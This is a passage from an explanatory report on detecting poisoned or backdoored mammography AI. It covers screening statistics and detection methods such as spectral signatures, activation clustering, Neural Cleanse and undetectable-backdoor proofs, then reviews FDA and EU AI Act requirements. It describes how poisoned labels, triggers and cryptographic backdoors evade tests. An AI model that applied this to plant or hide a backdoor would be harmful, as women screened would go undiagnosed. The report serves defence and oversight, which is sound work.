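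The AI's flag rate would not reveal tampering that lowered only the scores of cancers. Suppose the AI normally flags 130 women in every 1,000, and tampering hides one cancer in ten. With 6 detectable cancers per 1,000 women, the number of flags would fall from 130 to about 129.4. A programme has to count cancers to find that kind of error.

### How long would a silent loss take to show?

Screening finds so few cancers that the number varies a good deal from year to year by chance. A unit that screens 20,000 women a year and finds 6 cancers per 1,000 expects 120. The standard deviation for a count of rare events is about the square root of the expected number, which here is about 11, so a count anywhere from 109 to 131 would be unremarkable.

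If a tampered model caused the unit to miss 10% of these cancers, the unit would find 12 fewer. That is barely more than the normal variation, so nobody could distinguish it from an ordinary bad year.

Statisticians often treat a difference of two standard deviations as worth investigating. If N is the expected number of cancers and d the share lost, the loss reaches that size when

d × N = 2 × √N, which gives N = 4/d²

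For a 10% loss, N is 4/0.01, or 400 cancers. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the unit would expect to reach that number after screening about 67,000 women, which takes three years and four months. Halving the loss quadruples the wait, because d is squared.

The calculation can be combined with the earlier example, in which a model gave falsely low scores to 60 of 600 cancers. Both the number of cancers missed and the time it would take to notice the problem depend on who else reads the images.

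| Who reads the affected examinations | Share of all cancers missed | Women needed for a signal | Time for a unit screening 20,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10% | 67,000 | 3.3 years |
| One radiologist who trusts the low score too much | 4% | 417,000 | 21 years |
| One radiologist who does not rely on the score | 1.4% | 3.4 million | 170 years |

In the lower rows, the harm is smaller and statistics are less likely ever to reveal it. If a model made the unit miss half of its cancers, a signal would appear after about 2,700 women had been screened, or seven weeks, so the attack would probably be detected soon.

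These times are optimistic. With 400 expected cancers, a true 10% loss has only a 50% chance of producing a count low enough to raise the alarm. For an 80% chance, the unit would need about 780 expected cancers, or six and a half years of screening. The calculation also assumes that the unit knows its normal detection rate exactly. The five English services in Kelly's study of past examinations found between 7.1 and 8.8 cancers per 1,000 women, so a 10% difference between two services is not unusual. A unit's own rate can also shift when it invites more first-time attenders or buys a better machine.

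Checking more often, or in more places, produces more false alarms. By chance alone, a count falls at least two standard deviations below its expected value about once in 44 times. If each of the 84 NHS units in the older recall study had checked its count against that threshold once a year, about two would have raised a false alarm each year.

Pooling the figures helps much more. The English recall figures in the previous section imply that the programme screens about 2.1 million women a year. If every unit used the same tampered version, the programme would screen 67,000 women with it in less than two weeks, although doing their biopsies and collecting the results would take longer. In practice, units may use different products and versions, and an average over all of them could hide the affected one, so a national analysis would have to group the results by AI version.

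A programme whose radiologists read every image properly can also test for tampering more quickly by checking how the AI scored the cancers they found. Suppose again that the software normally fails to give its top score to 13% of these cancers. Of 120 cancers, that is about 15 or 16, with a standard deviation of nearly 4. If tampering lowered the scores of one cancer in ten, the number would rise to about 26. The unit could reach a two-standard-deviation signal after about 60 cancers, or six months of screening, compared with more than three years if it only counted cancers.

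This test works only for cancers that somebody finds. If the AI reads alone, the comparison never includes the cancers it misses, and if a single reader trusts its low scores too much, the comparison leaves out many of them. Independent human reading therefore protects women and also provides the data for the quickest check.

### Why interval cancers are a clearer but later signal

Interval cancers are less common than screen-detected ones, so a change of the same number of cases is easier to notice. In Kelly's study of past examinations, about 3 in every 1,000 women had an interval cancer during the three years between screens. A unit that screens 20,000 women would therefore expect about 60, with a standard deviation of about 8. If all 12 missed cancers appeared before the next screen, they would raise this count by 1.5 standard deviations, whereas missing them would lower the number found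 at screening by only 1.1 standard deviations.

The advantage disappears if most of the missed cancers grow slowly. In the Finnish patients described earlier, only 28 of the 127 overlooked cancers appeared between screens. At that rate, 12 missed cancers would add about 3 interval cancers to the expected 60, an increase nobody would notice.

A programme can learn more from individual interval cancers than from their total once radiologists have reviewed the earlier mammograms. Reviewers in the Scottish study classified 86 interval cancers and found only three in which the tumour was clearly visible on the earlier image. Mia would have recalled all three women. Three cases are far too few to calculate a rate, but an obvious tumour with a low AI score should be uncommon. Several such cases from the same model version would justify an investigation long before the total number of interval cancers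 looked abnormal.

The drawback is having to wait up to three years. The hospital that treats a woman may also have to report the diagnosis back to the screening programme. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to allow for late appointments. They also found that local databases were missing some interval cancers, which they corrected using national records. In Scotland, 70 of the 156 interval cancers were still unclassified at publication because the COVID-19 pandemic had delayed the reviews.

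The vendor may have replaced the model by the time the evidence is complete, since the products described earlier received new clearances after roughly 12 to 17 months. The hospital would then need the old version, or at least its stored scores, to find out what went wrong.

### Reports of device problems to the FDA

In the US, manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that one of their devices may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause either. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database. Reports of faulty mammography software could appear there, but a limited search found no figures that separate cancers missed because of such software from other problems.

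Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. The reports do not include the number of examinations the software has read, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. They also depend on someone connecting the harm with the device. A technician knows at once when the software crashes or returns no result, but a missed cancer may take years to appear, and by then the doctor may have no reason to look up the AI's score. Reports are therefore likely to over-represent visible breakdowns. An absence of missed-cancer reports for a product could mean that the software was working well, or that nobody had traced a late diagnosis back to it.

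## Can tampering be found by testing the data or the model?

Screening statistics could take years to reveal that a model misses a few more cancers than it should, so vendors and hospitals have good reason to look for tampering before using it. A vendor can examine both the training data and the finished model, but a hospital usually has only the model and may only be able to run mammograms through it and look at the scores. Several tests catch crude tampering well in experiments, but most of those experiments used small photographs rather than mammograms.

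### Labels, copies and contributors

The most direct way to check training data is to compare each label with the patient's medical record. An image labelled "cancer" should have a matching biopsy report, and one labelled "normal" should have follow-up long enough to rule out a tumour that the first reading missed.

A vendor that cannot check every label can check a random sample. For a 95% chance of including at least one false label, the sample size should be about 3 divided by the share of labels that are false. If 250 of one hospital's 20,000 labels are false, the vendor needs to check about 240. If the same 250 are spread through an archive of a million labels, it needs to check about 12,000. Sampling 240 labels from each of 50 hospitals also adds up to 12,000, but the vendor can start with the hospitals it has most reason to doubt.

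A single false label is weak evidence of tampering, because every archive contains honest mistakes, but twenty from the same user account would be much more suspicious. Checking labels also misses images that were altered but have the correct diagnosis.

Duplicate images can also be a sign of tampering. In many backdoor experiments, researchers copy images from one class, add the trigger and give the copies a false label. If an attacker did this with mammograms already in the archive, the archive would contain pairs of nearly identical images of the same breast with different diagnoses. Software can find such pairs by comparing shrunken versions of the images, but only if the original is still in the archive.

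In federated learning, the server can also look for tampering by comparing participants' whole models. Korobeinikov, Chuprov and Reznik (2024), in *Towards More Robust Federated Learning with Medical Imaging Model Anomaly Detection*, divided 4,708 chest X-rays among ten simulated participants and swapped every label at two of them. After each round, the server grouped the participants' models by similarity and measured each model's distance from the centre of the main group. Participants near the centre gradually gained trust, while distant ones lost it quickly. The server excluded untrusted participants from all later rounds, whereas robust aggregation only limits a bad update's influence. The server detected both corrupted participants in every simulation.

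The test was easy because the researchers had divided the X-rays at random, which gave the eight honest participants very similar data, and because the two corrupted participants had no correct labels at all. Real hospitals differ much more from each other, and one with 250 false labels among 20,000 would be much harder to detect.

### Spectral signatures

An altered image that looks ordinary may still stand out inside the model. Before a neural network calculates a score, it turns the image into a long list of numbers, called a representation. A trigger is an excellent clue to the false label, so training tends to amplify it in these numbers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, named the resulting trace a spectral signature and proposed a way to search for it:

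1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all images with the same label, such as "normal", and record their representations in one of the model's last layers.
3. Calculate the average representation and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction, v, in which the results vary most.
5. Give each image an outlier score.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new model from the start.

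The outlier score measures how far an image lies from the average along that direction:

score = ((representation − average) · v)²

Suppose each representation has only two numbers, the average is (4, 2), and v is (0.6, 0.8). An image represented by (5, 2) differs from the average by (1, 0) and scores 0.6², or 0.36. An image represented by (7, 6) differs by (3, 4) and scores (1.8 + 3.2)², or 25.

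The method also needs an upper limit on the number of altered images, which the vendor has to guess. For each label, it removes one and a half times that number. With a limit of 250, the vendor would discard 375 images per label, at least 125 of them unaltered.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adding 250 or 500 altered images to a class of 5,000. Before cleaning, the models misread 74% to nearly 100% of test images with the trigger. The cleaning removed every altered image in 9 of the 16 main experiments and left 57 of 250 in the worst. After retraining, the models misread images with the trigger at most 0.8 percentage points more often than a model trained on clean data. Searching the images themselves did not work, because photographs vary too much for the altered ones to stand out.

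The method assumes that the altered and honest images have clearly different average representations. The team proved that it will separate them if

(distance between the averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

ε is the share of images with that label that were altered, and σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation within each group, in any direction. When ε is smaller, the distance has to be larger. The table applies the formula to 250 altered images, assuming nearly all the images have the same label.

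| Where the vendor searches | Altered share | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| An update of 10,000 images | 2.5% | 15σ |
| One hospital's 20,000 images | 1.25% | 22σ |
| An archive of a million images | 0.025% | 155σ |

The method can work at shorter distances, but without a guarantee. Abtahi and colleagues recommend spectral signatures, together with checks on incoming data, as the main defence against their hypothetical pneumonia attack on a dataset of a million images. This attack corresponds to the last row of the table, where the guarantee is hardest to obtain. Searching each hospital's images separately would help.

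Mammograms also vary for many reasons unrelated to tampering. The direction in which "normal" images differ most could separate two makes of X-ray machine, and the highest scores might then go to images of women with implants or to the few images from a rare machine. The photograph experiments are somewhat reassuring, because when the team merged cats and dogs into one, more varied class, the method still removed all the altered images given that label. But merging cats and dogs is a milder test than combining mammograms from dozens of hospitals.

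### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) start from a similar idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. A backdoored model may classify two images as "normal" for different reasons, one because it shows healthy tissue and the other because it contains the trigger. The difference should be visible in the activations, the outputs of the model's artificial neurons.

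The method trains a model on the suspect data and records each training image's activations in the last layer before the output. It sorts these by label, compresses them to a few numbers per image, and splits each label's images into two clusters with a standard procedure called k-means. K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the vendor needs another test to decide whether one of them is suspicious. The researchers suggest three:

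- **Relative size.** In their experiments, clean data split into roughly equal halves, while altered images formed a small cluster of their own.
- **Silhouette score.** For each image, let a be its average distance to the others in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all images. A score near 1 means two well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that the split is artificial. The team suggests a limit between 0.10 and 0.15.
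- **Reclassification.** The vendor trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and runs the removed images through it. If the new model classifies most of them differently from their labels, the labels were probably false.

The last test suits mammography best because a radiologist can check its result. For example, if a cluster contains 250 images labelled "normal" and the new model scores 190 of them as cancer, a radiologist could look at those 190 for tumours.

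All three tests depend on the altered images forming their own cluster. This happened more than 99% of the time in the experiments, which used handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. Altered images can fail to separate when the trigger is very subtle, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. If mammograms split by X-ray machine or breast density instead, a small group of altered ones could also be hidden inside a much larger cluster.

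Clean data can also look suspicious. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found features that acted like triggers in models nobody had tampered with. Activation clustering could not tell clean sets from sets that included images with these features, and many clean sets had the higher silhouette scores. This task was harder than the one Chen and colleagues designed the method for, because the models had never trained on the trigger images with false labels.

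### Tests on medical images

Medical tests of these methods have used very small images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines both methods in a free program and evaluates it on CIFAR-10 and on chest X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels, from the same collection Korobeinikov and colleagues used. As an important precaution, the program has no access to the record of which images the researchers altered until it has finished searching.

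A limited search found no test of backdoor detection on mammograms, at full or reduced resolution. The mammograms in the Pittsburgh image-editing study had roughly 8 to 14 million pixels before the team shrank them, more than 10,000 times as many as these X-rays. The existing experiments don't show how many altered mammograms a vendor would find, or how many unaltered ones it would discard.

### Searching a finished model for a trigger

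Someone who has the model but not its training data can try to work out what a trigger would look like. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, names Neural Cleanse as the first method to do this. For each possible output, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that, when applied to every test image, makes the model give that output. In a clean model, this should take a fairly large change. If a tiny change is enough for one output but not for the others, that output may have a backdoor.

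Neural Cleanse compares the changes needed to produce each output and looks for one much smaller than the median. This is a problem for a mammography model that only distinguishes cancer from normal, because it has just two outputs. If producing one output takes a change to 100 pixels and the other takes 900, the median is 500 and both are 400 away from it, so neither is an outlier. A vendor could instead compare the results with those from other models of the same design, trained on data it trusts.

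Finding a small trigger would not prove tampering either, because models can learn such cues by accident, as Tsue and colleagues' model did with the view markers. The search is also slow. It works best if the trigger is small and the same in every image, and would probably miss a backdoor that responds to a natural feature such as dense tissue.

### Pruning and retraining

Other methods try to remove a backdoor without finding it first. In fine-pruning, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the defender runs trusted, clean images through the model, removes neurons that stay inactive, and stops when accuracy has fallen to a set limit. The defender then trains the remaining network a little further on the clean images. The method assumes that the backdoor depends on neurons that ordinary images do not activate. *SoK* notes, however, that some neurons serve both the normal task and the backdoor,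 so removing them also affects ordinary results.

Pruning could harm some of the women screened. A neuron that stays inactive on a few thousand trusted mammograms might respond to a rare type of tumour missing from that set. Removing the neuron could make the model miss that tumour, and overall accuracy would hardly change. A vendor that prunes a model therefore has to retest it on uncommon cancers.

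Further training on clean images greatly reduced backdoors in some of the experiments described earlier but only partly reduced them in others. In a master's thesis, *Data Poisoning attacks in Machine Learning*, Song (2025) tried a more targeted repair, retraining models on a small set of images that contained the trigger but had correct labels. This strongly reduced the backdoor without harming ordinary performance. It worked only when the type of trigger was already known, so it can repair a model after an investigation but cannot find tampering.

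A model may also contain more than one backdoor. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) tested existing defences, including Neural Cleanse and spectral signatures, against several attacks at once, and each defence failed some of the tests. Spectral signatures did best on CIFAR-10 but failed on traffic signs. Another defence stopped the attacks on CIFAR-10 only by discarding so much data that the model did no better than guessing. As used in this study, spectral signatures also removed 15% of the images in each class, which in mammography would mean discarding 15% of the confirmed cancers from the training data.

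### What a reference set can prove

A reference set is a fixed, protected set of mammograms with known outcomes that a hospital or vendor runs through each model version. Testers can use the results to estimate an upper limit on how often the model fails on ordinary cases, but they cannot use them to show that the model has no backdoor.

Suppose the set contains 300 cancers that the accepted version flags, and a new version flags them all too. If the new version missed a fraction p of such cancers in general, the chance of it flagging all 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the upper 95% bound on the miss rate is about 1%. For larger sets, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of cancers.

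| Cancers in the set | Upper 95% bound if none fails |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In a programme with 600 detectable cancers per 100,000 women, a failure rate of at most 1% would mean at most 6 falsely low scores. That is a useful guarantee against tampering like that in the earlier example, which affected 60. If the new version failed on 3 of the 300 cancers, the bound would rise to about 2.6%.

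The bound applies only to cancers like those in the set. If 11% of them are in women with extremely dense breasts, as in the English cohort described earlier, the set has 33 such cancers. Even with no failures among those 33, the failure rate in that group could still be almost 9%. The result also does not apply to machines or tumour types missing from the set.

Failures that depend on a trigger are the hardest to find with a test set. If the trigger is a natural feature present in 1 of every 100 mammograms with cancer, a test set of 300 such mammograms has a 95% chance of including it at least once, though a single failure could be mistaken for an ordinary miss. If the feature is present in only 1 of 10,000, the chance is 3%. If the trigger is a mark that an attacker adds to images later, the chance is zero, however many genuine mammograms the hospital collects.

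The set also has to stay secret from anyone who could alter the model. Otherwise they could train the model to do well on those 300 women and badly on others.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would defeat every practical test of a certain kind. In their scenario, a customer pays a dishonest company to train a model. The company delivers a model that works as promised, but it keeps a secret key that lets it change any image very slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer.

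The researchers call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model apart from an honestly trained one. They prove that such backdoors are possible in two situations, which differ in how much of the model the tester can see.

In the black-box case, the tester can submit images and see the results but cannot inspect the model itself. The proof uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The backdoor responds only to an image that carries a valid signature. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so a tester would have to break the signature scheme to find even one image on which the backdoored and original models differ. The method works for any classifier, so it would also work for a mammography model. The proof assumes only that some calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to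 reverse, which nearly all modern cryptography also assumes.

In the white-box case, the tester has all the weights and the training data. The researchers prove that tampering can be undetectable in this case for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. The dishonest company uses the correct data and training procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's fixed first layer. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that experts believe are too hard for any efficient program. Spectral signatures would also fail to detect it.

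The white-box result does not cover the deep networks that read mammograms. Developers usually start these networks from random numbers too, but then adjust all the layers in training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. The black-box backdoor is more general, but someone with full access to the network can find it more easily because the researchers did not try to hide the signature check from inspection.

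Retraining may not remove such a backdoor. The team also proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one that gives identical results but stays unchanged when retrained with the standard method. The converted network has one extra layer, so a vendor that knows its own design might notice it, but a hospital that receives only the finished product probably would not.

Two things limit what the theorem implies for screening. First, it concerns a dishonest trainer, not someone who slips false examples into a hospital archive. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data are probably detectable, because methods such as spectral signatures can find them. Second, an undetectable backdoor must almost never affect ordinary images, or a tester could find it by trying enough of them. Testing can therefore, in principle, expose a model that misses many cancers in unaltered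 mammograms. To harm many women with an undetectable backdoor, an attacker would also need to keep altering their images.

Verified training is one of two proposed defences that do not require finding the backdoor. The company training the model proves mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which the customer could supply. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and the method is hard to apply when the company also chooses the data and the design.

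The other defence adds random noise to several copies of an image and averages the model's scores. This cancels the effect of any alteration that is small compared with the noise. It fails against larger alterations, and more noise makes the model less accurate. In mammography, the noise could hide tiny calcifications, so a screening programme would have to measure how many cancers the defence caused it to miss.

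### Comparing versions and vendors

Even if no test set reveals a backdoor, a hospital could still detect it when someone uses it. If the hospital runs each new mammogram through a second, independent model, an image with the trigger will get a low score from the tampered model and may get a high one from the other. The hospital does not need to guess the trigger, because the attacker supplies it.

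The simplest comparison is between a product's new version and its previous one. Some differences are normal. In the study of two versions mentioned earlier, at least 6% of screen-detected cancers rose to the top score with the newer one. Cancers whose scores fall deserve more attention, especially if they come from one hospital, one machine or one group of women.

Abtahi and colleagues propose a broader system called MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity). It runs several models side by side and shows doctors where the results differ, instead of combining them into one answer. For medical images, they suggest using the current version of a model, its two previous versions and models from other vendors.

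MEDLEY would first record how often the models disagree in normal use, then look for changes, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients. If the vendors' current models agree with each other but differ from older versions, that would be taken as a sign of a legitimate change in medicine or technology. If one vendor's model differs from all the others, staff would investigate that product.

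The researchers label all of these arrangements "unvalidated", and they have not measured how much computing they need, how many alerts they produce or how often those alerts are false. There could be many alerts. The researchers cite disagreement between expert radiologists in about 3% to 5% of cases. If the models disagreed equally often, they would disagree on 600 to 1,000 cases a year in a unit that screens 20,000 women annually. Tampering that affected a tenth of the unit's 120 detectable cancers would add at most 12 disagreements.

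Ordinary failures would also fit MEDLEY's pattern for tampering. The ProFound AI software in the Swiss study, which handled Philips images poorly, would have looked like one vendor's tampered model if it had been compared with products that handled those images well. An alert would still have been useful, since either kind of failure can harm women, but staff would have needed other evidence to find the cause.

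### Would related models fail together?

Comparing a model with others helps only if they do not share its fault. Suppose three models each miss 10% of cancers. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same cancer in 1 in 1,000 cases. If a common fault caused all the misses, all three would miss the same cancer in 1 in 10 cases, and comparing their results would not reveal any of the misses.

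Successive versions of one vendor's model are the most closely related, because a backdoor can pass from one to the next through the archive or the weights. A backdoor introduced four versions ago could be present in all three versions that MEDLEY would compare, the current one and two older ones.

Products from different vendors can be related too. Abtahi and colleagues describe another hypothetical scenario, in which an attacker adds 1,000 to 2,000 altered samples to the training data of a pretrained medical model. Between 50 and 200 institutions then adapt the model for their own use, and the backdoor survives in all their versions. The paper also calls diversity of design "robust protection" and argues that models with different designs, training methods and data are unlikely to share the same weakness. That is plausible if all three differ, but a different design alone would not help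 if two vendors had trained on the same altered images.

The search found no experiment that tested whether related mammography models inherit the same backdoor. In the closest evidence, Zhou and colleagues designed adversarial noise against a stand-in model and then tried it on their target model. The stand-in's AUC fell to 0, meaning that it ranked every woman with cancer below every woman without. The target's AUC also fell, but by less when the two models were of different types. The attack altered the images rather than the model, so the results do not show how a backdoor would spread.

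Commercial systems can also err in the same direction without tampering. Mia and Google's system, for example, both flagged too many women on the Selenia Dimensions, a mammography machine. A hospital using one to check the other might have taken their agreement as confirmation that the results were right. Before relying on a second product, a hospital therefore needs to ask both vendors which image archives and pretrained weights they used, and which machines they tested their models on.

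## What must vendors do to protect a model and its updates?

Testing cannot rule out every backdoor, so a vendor also has to control who can change the training data, the weights and the release files. US law requires vendors of connected medical devices to have a process for keeping the devices secure, but it does not require anyone to test a model for poisoned training data. EU law has a rule that explicitly covers data poisoning, but it will not apply to medical devices before August 2028.

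### What US law requires

The main US law is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers "cyber devices". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as one that contains software the vendor has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly, so a USB port is enough even if the vendor never meant the device to go online. A mammography product that receives images from other hospital computers would almost certainly qualify.

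The law has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023. It gives the vendor of a cyber device three main duties:

- It must give the FDA a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing security weaknesses after the product goes on sale.
- It must maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must also release patches, on a regular cycle for ordinary weaknesses and as soon as possible for critical ones.
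- It must give the FDA a software bill of materials, which is a list of the product's software components.

The FDA counts update servers among the "related systems", so the second duty also covers the computers that deliver a new model to hospitals. The law also lets the FDA add requirements by regulation. Blue Goat Cyber, a company that sells security services to device makers, reports that the FDA had not done so by mid-2026.

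Vendors must also follow binding quality management rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. These rules require vendors to validate their software, manage its risks and control their suppliers. A vendor could reasonably treat a hospital that provides labelled mammograms as a supplier, but section 524B does not mention training data, and a software patch does not usually fix a false label in an archive.

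### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how vendors can meet these duties. The guidance is not binding, and a vendor may use another approach that satisfies the law. The current edition dates from 3 February 2026. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, links the revisions in that edition to the new quality rules.

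The FDA recommends that a vendor start with a threat model, an account of how someone could attack the product and what would stop them. The vendor should assume that an attacker controls the hospital network, and should include risks from suppliers, manufacturing and updates. It should rate each risk by how easily someone could exploit it, because past incidents are a poor guide to deliberate attacks. So a vendor can't dismiss tampering just because nobody has reported a tampered mammography model. It should also describe how it would defend against a single attack that could harm many patients, such as altering a release.

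The FDA's list of security tests includes scans for known weaknesses, code analysis, fuzz testing (feeding the software malformed or unexpected inputs) and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. None of these is a test for poisoning. Fuzz testing, for example, could reveal that a damaged image file crashes the software, but not that the model gives a valid mammogram a false score.

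Poisoning tests are not compulsory, but the FDA recommends testing every defence in the threat model. A vendor that lists poisoning as a threat should therefore show that its defence works. A submission may also include poisoning tests because an FDA reviewer asked for them.

FDA reviewers seem to be asking vendors about AI security. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA security questions specific to AI, including questions about data poisoning. The firm gives no figures, and it stands to gain if device makers feel they need advice, but it also sees correspondence that the public does not.

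The guidance has a weakness on retraining. When a vendor submits a modified device, the FDA asks for less security documentation if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. A mammography model retrained on new images could fit that description, even though poisoned data would get in during retraining. The FDA still intends to consider known security concerns whatever the change, so a reviewer could ask for more documentation.

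### The draft guidance on AI

The FDA has written about poisoning in more detail, but only in draft guidance from January 2025. According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the draft describes data poisoning as deliberately injecting inauthentic or maliciously modified data. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists poisoning among the risks that vendors of cyber devices should address in their submissions. Hogan Lovells attributes several protective measures to the FDA, including checking where data came from, recording hashes (digital fingerprints) of the training data, restricting access and monitoring the model's performance.

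In July 2026, FDA's page for *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) still labeled the guidance "Not for implementation". The final version may take a while, since FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts it on the B-list, the second of three lists of planned guidance. Even the final version would only be a recommendation.

| US text | Status | Relevance to a tampered model |
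|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding | Secure processes, patches and a component list, with no mention of poisoning |
| Quality management rules | Binding | Software validation, risk management and control of suppliers |
| Cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Recommendation | Threat model, security tests and signed updates, but no named poisoning test |
| PCCP guidance, December 2024 | Recommendation | How to plan later changes, including retraining |
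| AI guidance, January 2025 | Draft | Names data poisoning as a risk to address |

### What a list of components can reveal

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. It should include the vendor's own components, commercial and open-source ones, and any other software they depend on. Section 524B requires the vendor to give the list to the FDA. The FDA also recommends giving customers a machine-readable copy, with the date when support for each component ends.

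Suppose researchers discover a flaw in a certain version of MONAI, the medical imaging library. A hospital with component lists for all its products could find out in minutes which ones contain that version, instead of writing to every vendor.

The list would not help much against poisoned data, because it covers software and the false labels are in the training archive. Two models with identical component lists can have completely different weights. The list might also omit a library the vendor used only during training, because that library is not part of the product the hospital installs. To cover these gaps, a vendor would need a similar list for its datasets and pretrained weights, which section 524B does not require.

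### How a change control plan works

A vendor that expects to retrain its model can ask the FDA to authorise a PCCP. The plan is optional, and few of the mammography products described earlier have one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides it into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the vendor intends to make.
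2. The modification protocol explains how the vendor will develop, test and release them. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the vendor will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the product. If the vendor follows the protocol, the FDA does not have to review the retrained model before hospitals receive it, so the protocol must include the checks that a new review would otherwise provide.

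A hypothetical vendor has a plan that lets it retrain a model for a new X-ray machine. It collects 10,000 images, 2,000 from each of five hospitals. At one of the hospitals, someone has changed the labels of 250 images from "cancer" to "normal". The table shows what each part of a well-written plan could catch.

| Part of the plan | What the vendor does | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Limits the change to images from the new machine | A model that also scores images from older machines differently |
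| Data management | Compares labels with pathology reports, hospital by hospital | The 250 false labels |
| Retraining | Uses the approved code, settings and starting weights | A substituted starting file or unapproved extra images |
| Performance evaluation | Tests the new model on separate images with known outcomes | A broad loss of accuracy, or a loss in a group with enough test cases |
| Update procedures | Signs the release and keeps the old version available | A file altered after signing |
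| Impact assessment | Names poisoning as a risk and assigns a control to it | Nothing directly, but it can commit the vendor to the label check |

The vendor has the best chance of catching this attack during data management, before training. The false labels make up 2.5% of the update but 12.5% of the images from the hospital concerned. If the vendor checks 24 randomly chosen labels from each hospital, it has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false label. One person could probably check all 120 labels in a few days. If the vendor found a false label, it would then have to examine the rest of that hospital's labels to determine whether the cause was an honest mistake or deliberate tampering.

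The performance test is less dependable, because a pass mark based on the average can hide a serious loss in a small group. Suppose a share g of all cancers belongs to the affected group. The overall AUC is then

AUC = (1 − g) × (AUC for the other cancers) + g × (AUC for the affected cancers)

If the group has 2% of the cancers, it would include 12 women in a programme with 600 detectable cancers. If the AUC for this group falls from 0.95 to 0.50, the overall AUC falls only from 0.95 to 0.941. With a confidence interval of 0.01 on either side, the worst plausible drop would be 0.019. This hypothetical model would pass, because the MammoScreen 4 plan generally sets a limit of 0.02.

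A vendor can reduce this problem by setting a separate pass mark for each breast density, age group, machine and tumour type, though it would need many more cancers in its test set.

A plan can still make retraining safer. The vendor has to commit to its tests and pass marks before it sees the results, so it cannot quietly relax them when a new model fails. A new 510(k) submission would not necessarily catch the false labels either, because the FDA would mostly review results from the vendor's own tests.

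### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including adversarial images, data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training dataset, and model poisoning as manipulation of pretrained components used in training.

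This is more specific than any binding rule in the US, but the article doesn't require a particular test or set a pass mark. A vendor could argue that checking labels and restricting access are appropriate measures and that searching the finished model for triggers is not. The bodies that write technical standards and those that assess products will have to decide how much protection is enough.

Article 15 applies alongside the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Under that regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis generally falls into risk class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. A medical AI product that needs this assessment is therefore also high-risk under the AI Act. The vendor can put the evidence for both laws in one technical file, and the notified body checks both in one procedure. The AI Act also has a rule similar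 to the PCCP. If a system continues to learn after release, it does not need a new assessment for changes that the vendor planned and the first assessment covered.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in a package of amendments known as the Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Products already on the market by the later date will generally have to comply only once their design changes significantly.

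In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. If legislators adopt the proposal, Article 15 would no longer bind mammography vendors directly, and similar requirements would have to come through medical device law.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires vendors to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. Vendors must also specify what protection against unauthorised access the software needs, but the regulation doesn't mention poisoned training data.

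### The UK

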